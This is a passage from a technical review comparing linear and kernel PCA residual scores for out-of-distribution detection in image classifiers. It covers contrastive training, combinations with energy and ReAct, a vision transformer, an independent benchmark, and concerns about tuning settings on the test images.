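The type of image cannot explain where CoP fails, because LSUN and iSUN both contain scenes and CoP's error rate on iSUN is more than twice its rate on LSUN. CoRP's error rates are much more even, all between 19% and 22% except on Places365. The Gaussian kernel therefore seems to protect against the linear model's occasional serious failures more than it improves detection everywhere. Someone who doesn't know what novel inputs to expect may value this protection more than the average suggests.

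These results cannot show how much normalisation contributes on CIFAR-10, because the comparison does not include ordinary PCA. CoP alone is no better than energy, which has an FPR95 of 38.02% and a higher AUROC (93.05%, compared with 91.20% for CoP).

### Networks with contrastive training

Standard training only rewards a network for predicting the correct class. Supervised contrastive learning also uses class labels, but trains the network to give similar representations to images of the same class and dissimilar ones to images of different classes. Fang and colleagues repeated their tests on networks trained this way. Average FPR95 values for both kinds of training are:

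| Training data and method | Nearest neighbours | CoP | CoRP | Low-energy landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 53.97% | 58.40% | 48.60% | 38.15% |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 38.47% | 35.47% | 32.11% | 20.09% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 30.77% | 37.78% | 27.34% | 25.73% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 11.07% | 10.06% | 7.35% | 7.64% |

With contrastive training, CoP already outperforms the nearest-neighbour detector on both datasets. The nearest-neighbour detector can fit a region of any shape, so the better performance of CoP's flat model suggests that the normalised features of these networks lie closer to a flat subspace. This evidence is not conclusive, because nearest-neighbour distances have other weaknesses, such as sensitivity to the density of the training points.

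The Gaussian kernel adds less on these networks. On ImageNet, its contribution falls from 9.8 points to 3.4, and it raises AUROC by only 0.6. On CIFAR-10, its contribution falls from 10.4 points to 2.7, but CoP leaves fewer errors to remove. The kernel's contribution as a share of CoP's error rate is about the same on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of training (28% and 27%), while on ImageNet it falls from 17% to 9%.

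Contrastive training lowers CoP's FPR95 on ImageNet by 23 points, while the kernel and low-energy landmarks together achieve a 20-point reduction on the standard network. When retraining the classifier is possible, it could therefore help more than using a nonlinear detector.

Low-energy landmarks improve on CoRP by 12 points on the contrastive ImageNet network, but they do worse on textures, where FPR95 rises from 10.23% to 24.49%. On CIFAR-10, they improve results by 1.6 points with standard training but don't help with contrastive training. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two approximations perform about equally well on small datasets and that landmarks do better on complex ones.

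### Combinations with other scores

The strongest ImageNet results multiply one minus the residual by another detector's score, following Guan and colleagues. Their regularised PCA error serves here as a linear baseline. In the next table, "best flat" is the lower average FPR95 of this regularised residual and CoP:

| Other score | ResNet50, best flat | ResNet50, CoRP | MobileNet, best flat | MobileNet, CoRP |
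|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 62.28% | 54.46% | 66.72% | 65.36% |
| Energy | 47.02% | 32.65% | 50.72% | 44.70% |
| BATS | 30.29% | 24.41% | 44.29% | 38.30% |
| ReAct | 18.66% | 17.68% | 36.75% | 34.66% |

CoRP has the lowest error rate in every row. Its lead ranges from 1 to 14 points and is smallest on ResNet50 with ReAct, the strongest partner. Broken down by the type of novel image, that last comparison looks less favourable to the curved model:

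| Novel images | Regularised PCA with ReAct | CoRP with ReAct | Low-energy landmarks with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10.17% | 10.77% | 8.83% |
| SUN | 18.50% | 18.70% | 12.20% |
| Places | 27.31% | 28.69% | 22.98% |
| Textures | 18.67% | 12.57% | 17.02% |
| Average | 18.66% | 17.68% | 15.26% |

When combined with ReAct's score, the linear residual is slightly better than CoRP on three of the four sets, and CoRP leads on average only because of textures. When the residuals are used alone, CoRP's advantage comes from species and scenes instead. ReAct's score already detects species and scenes fairly well but not textures, so adding a residual matters most on textures. On MobileNet, the linear residual is better on both sets of scenes and CoRP is better on the other two sets.

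Low-energy landmarks do better than the linear residual on all four sets. They lower the average by 3.4 points on ResNet50 and by 10.3 points on MobileNet, from 36.75% to 26.42%. These are the best results for a kernel method combined with ReAct, but part of the gain may come from how the landmarks are selected.

Multiplication also makes the comparison depend on the scale of each residual. Suppose two inputs have residuals of 0.1 and 0.3 and energies of 10 and 12. Their combined scores are 9.0 and 8.4, so the first looks more ordinary. Halving both residuals keeps their order but changes the combined scores to 9.5 and 10.2, so the second now looks more ordinary. Residuals from different kernels have different typical sizes, so a small lead such as CoRP's 1 point may partly reflect which residual has a better scale. Fitting a scale factor for each residual would remove this difference.

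### A vision transformer

ViT-B/16 is a transformer image classifier. The version in the tests of Fang and colleagues learned first from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and then from ImageNet-1K. These are the average results on the same four sets of novel images:

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 56.75% | 86.65% |
| CoRP | 51.25% | 87.34% |
| Highest class probability | 49.84% | 87.11% |
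| Mahalanobis distance | 43.21% | 90.69% |
| Low-energy landmarks | 41.92% | 88.92% |
| Energy | 40.97% | 87.94% |
| ViM | 38.83% | 89.85% |
| NNGuide | 36.97% | 91.31% |
| CoRP and low-energy landmarks together | 32.20% | 88.59% |

On this network, CoRP performs about as well as the highest class probability, the simplest baseline. The landmark version is nine points better but still worse than energy on FPR95. ViM, which combines a residual from a linear subspace with the class outputs, beats both kernel detectors on both measures. NNGuide, which combines a nearest-neighbour search with energy, does better than ViM.

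There is no result for ordinary PCA or CoP on this network, so these figures don't show whether the Gaussian kernel helped. Normalisation may help less here than on ResNet50. Müller and Hein found that it made the Mahalanobis detector slightly worse on two vision transformers, though it improved the detector on most of the other networks they tested.

The two kernel scores combined have the lowest FPR95 of all the methods, which Fang and colleagues call a new best result. But the combination's average AUROC is lower than those of NNGuide, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance, and slightly lower than that of the landmarks alone. This is because of the Textures set, where the combination has an AUROC of 78%, compared with 89% for CoRP alone and 87% for the landmarks alone. Averaged over the other three sets, the combination has an AUROC of 92.1% and NNGuide 91.7%.

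A combination rarely does so much worse than both of its parts, so the texture result needs checking. If it is correct, the combination is risky for anyone who expects novel inputs of that kind.

### An independent benchmark

Fang and colleagues designed the kernel detectors and ran all the tests described so far. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who were not involved in that work, compare linear and kernel PCA residuals with 20 other scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

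The two main kinds of network in the experiments were VGG-13, a convolutional image classifier trained from scratch, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The training datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. For VGG-13, the experiments also compared three training methods, which differ in the loss function and in how the network learns to estimate its own confidence. Each combination of network type and training method had five runs with different random seeds.

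The novel images came from six collections, including house numbers, scenes and textures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted them into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images, measured in the features of CLIP, a network that relates images to text. The grouping depends on the training data. For example, house numbers are in the middle group for the CIFAR datasets but in the far group for TinyImageNet.

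Their main measure, AUGRC, averages over all thresholds how often the system accepts an input that it should have rejected. In the novelty tests, they compared novel inputs only with ordinary inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly. In that case

AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2

where π is the share of novel inputs. For a given test set, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC, except that a low AUGRC is good.

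For each network and distance group, they ranked the scores and used statistical tests to find those they could not distinguish from the best. The main winners were:

| Network | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy and the largest class output | Energy and scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries | Scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries, and NNGuide |
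| Vision transformer | No single family; linear PCA, ViM and NNGuide are among the winners | Kernel PCA, for three of the four training datasets | Linear residual, ViM and pNML, a likelihood-based score |

On VGG-13, neither PCA residual is among the scores that most often perform best. On the transformer, kernel PCA performs best in the middle group, while linear scores are among the best in the near and far groups. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, for example, kernel PCA alone performs best in the middle group, and the linear residual and ViM perform best in the far group.

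A curved model should help most when novel inputs lie inside the flat region but outside the curved one. Very different images probably lie outside both, which would explain why the linear residual is enough in the far group. By the same reasoning, kernel PCA should outperform the linear residual in the near group, but it does not.

Kernel PCA's lead in the middle group is also less certain than it appears in the table. The six collections are divided among three groups, with only about two in each, so one collection can have a large influence on a group's result. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not correct the main tests for the large number of comparisons. A correction would keep all the reported winners but may add others, so linear PCA could be tied with kernel PCA where kernel PCA appears to win alone.

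The difference between the two networks may come from neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class often shrink towards their mean, and the class means line up with the weights of the last layer. VGG-13 came close to this state, but the fine-tuned transformers did not. When every class is nearly a point, the distance to the nearest class mean captures most of the information useful for detecting novel inputs, so modeling the region the classes occupy adds less than it does when they remain spread out. However, the two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say that the association may not be causal.

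Measures of collapse were also used to predict which detectors would suit a new network. The predictions worked well when transferred from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. On fine-tuned transformers, where PCA residuals do best, the predicted shortlists of detectors were about as good as random ones of the same size. There is therefore no reliable way yet to tell from a network's geometry whether it needs a curved model.

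One of their experiments suggests an alternative to kernels. They fitted a separate linear subspace to each class, rather than one to all the training data, and used the subspace for the predicted class. This improved the linear PCA score in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on transformers. On transformers, the number of winning groups that included this score also rose from one to three. Several flat pieces can approximate a curved region, so class labels may provide some of the benefit of a kernel.

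In additional tests with 47 ImageNet networks, the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than either residual or any other score.

### Sensitivity to the settings and how they were chosen

PCA and CoP have one main setting, the number of components q. CoRP also needs γ and the number of random features, and the landmark version needs γ, the number of landmarks and a rule for choosing them. The kernel detectors therefore have more settings that someone could tune to the test data.

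Fang and colleagues found that CoP works best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the components keep about 90% of the variance. CoRP does not need to keep a very high share of the variance on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues suggest that CoRP's mapping concentrates the useful information in fewer components.

Results were best at moderate values of γ, as theory predicts, and the paper recommends tuning γ separately for each kind of ordinary data. The landmark version is more demanding because it must retain more than 99% of the variance and needs a more precise γ.

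The experiments varied one setting at a time and held the others fixed, including the explained variance ratio. The number of components q still changed with kernel width, because a narrower kernel needs more components to explain the same share of the variance. The curves for γ therefore mix the effects of kernel width and subspace size, and searching over both settings together might find a better pair.

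All these curves show error rates on the novel test images, and neither paper mentions a separate validation set. If Fang and colleagues chose the final settings from such curves, the reported results are better than a user without examples of the novel inputs could expect. They partly acknowledge the problem, listing manually selected kernels with "carefully-tuned parameters" as a limitation in 2024 and mentioning kernel tuning again in 2025.

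The learned Gaussian kernel weakens this objection because its parameters came from training images and labels alone. With random features, its FPR95 is 16 points lower than CoP's, so the kernel's advantage does not depend on using novel images to choose γ. It also outperforms CoRP with its hand-picked γ, perhaps because the manual search was coarse or because the learned kernel had more adjustable parameters, such as a separate width for each feature. The number of components may also have changed, and there is no evidence that Fang and colleagues chose it without using the test images.

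It is harder to tell whether the linear baseline was tuned equally. Fang and colleagues show how q affects CoP and CoRP, but not how it affects PCA on raw features. Ordinary PCA scores below chance on both sets of scenes, so a different q might change its average considerably. Part of the 26-point gain from normalisation could then come from a better q. The comparison between CoP and CoRP is fairer because both had a search over q, though only CoRP also had a γ to adjust.

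The existing ImageNet tests would allow a stricter comparison. For each detector, including ordinary PCA, one could choose the settings on three of the four sets of novel images and measure the error rate on the fourth, holding out each set in turn. A γ that suits only one kind of novel image would then no longer improve the score.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned every score on held-out ordinary data, without novel images. This treats linear and kernel PCA alike, but it means that AUGRC can only measure how well a score separates the classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. A γ that is good at finding mistakes may be poor at finding novel inputs. This could affect kernel PCA more than linear PCA, which has no γ.
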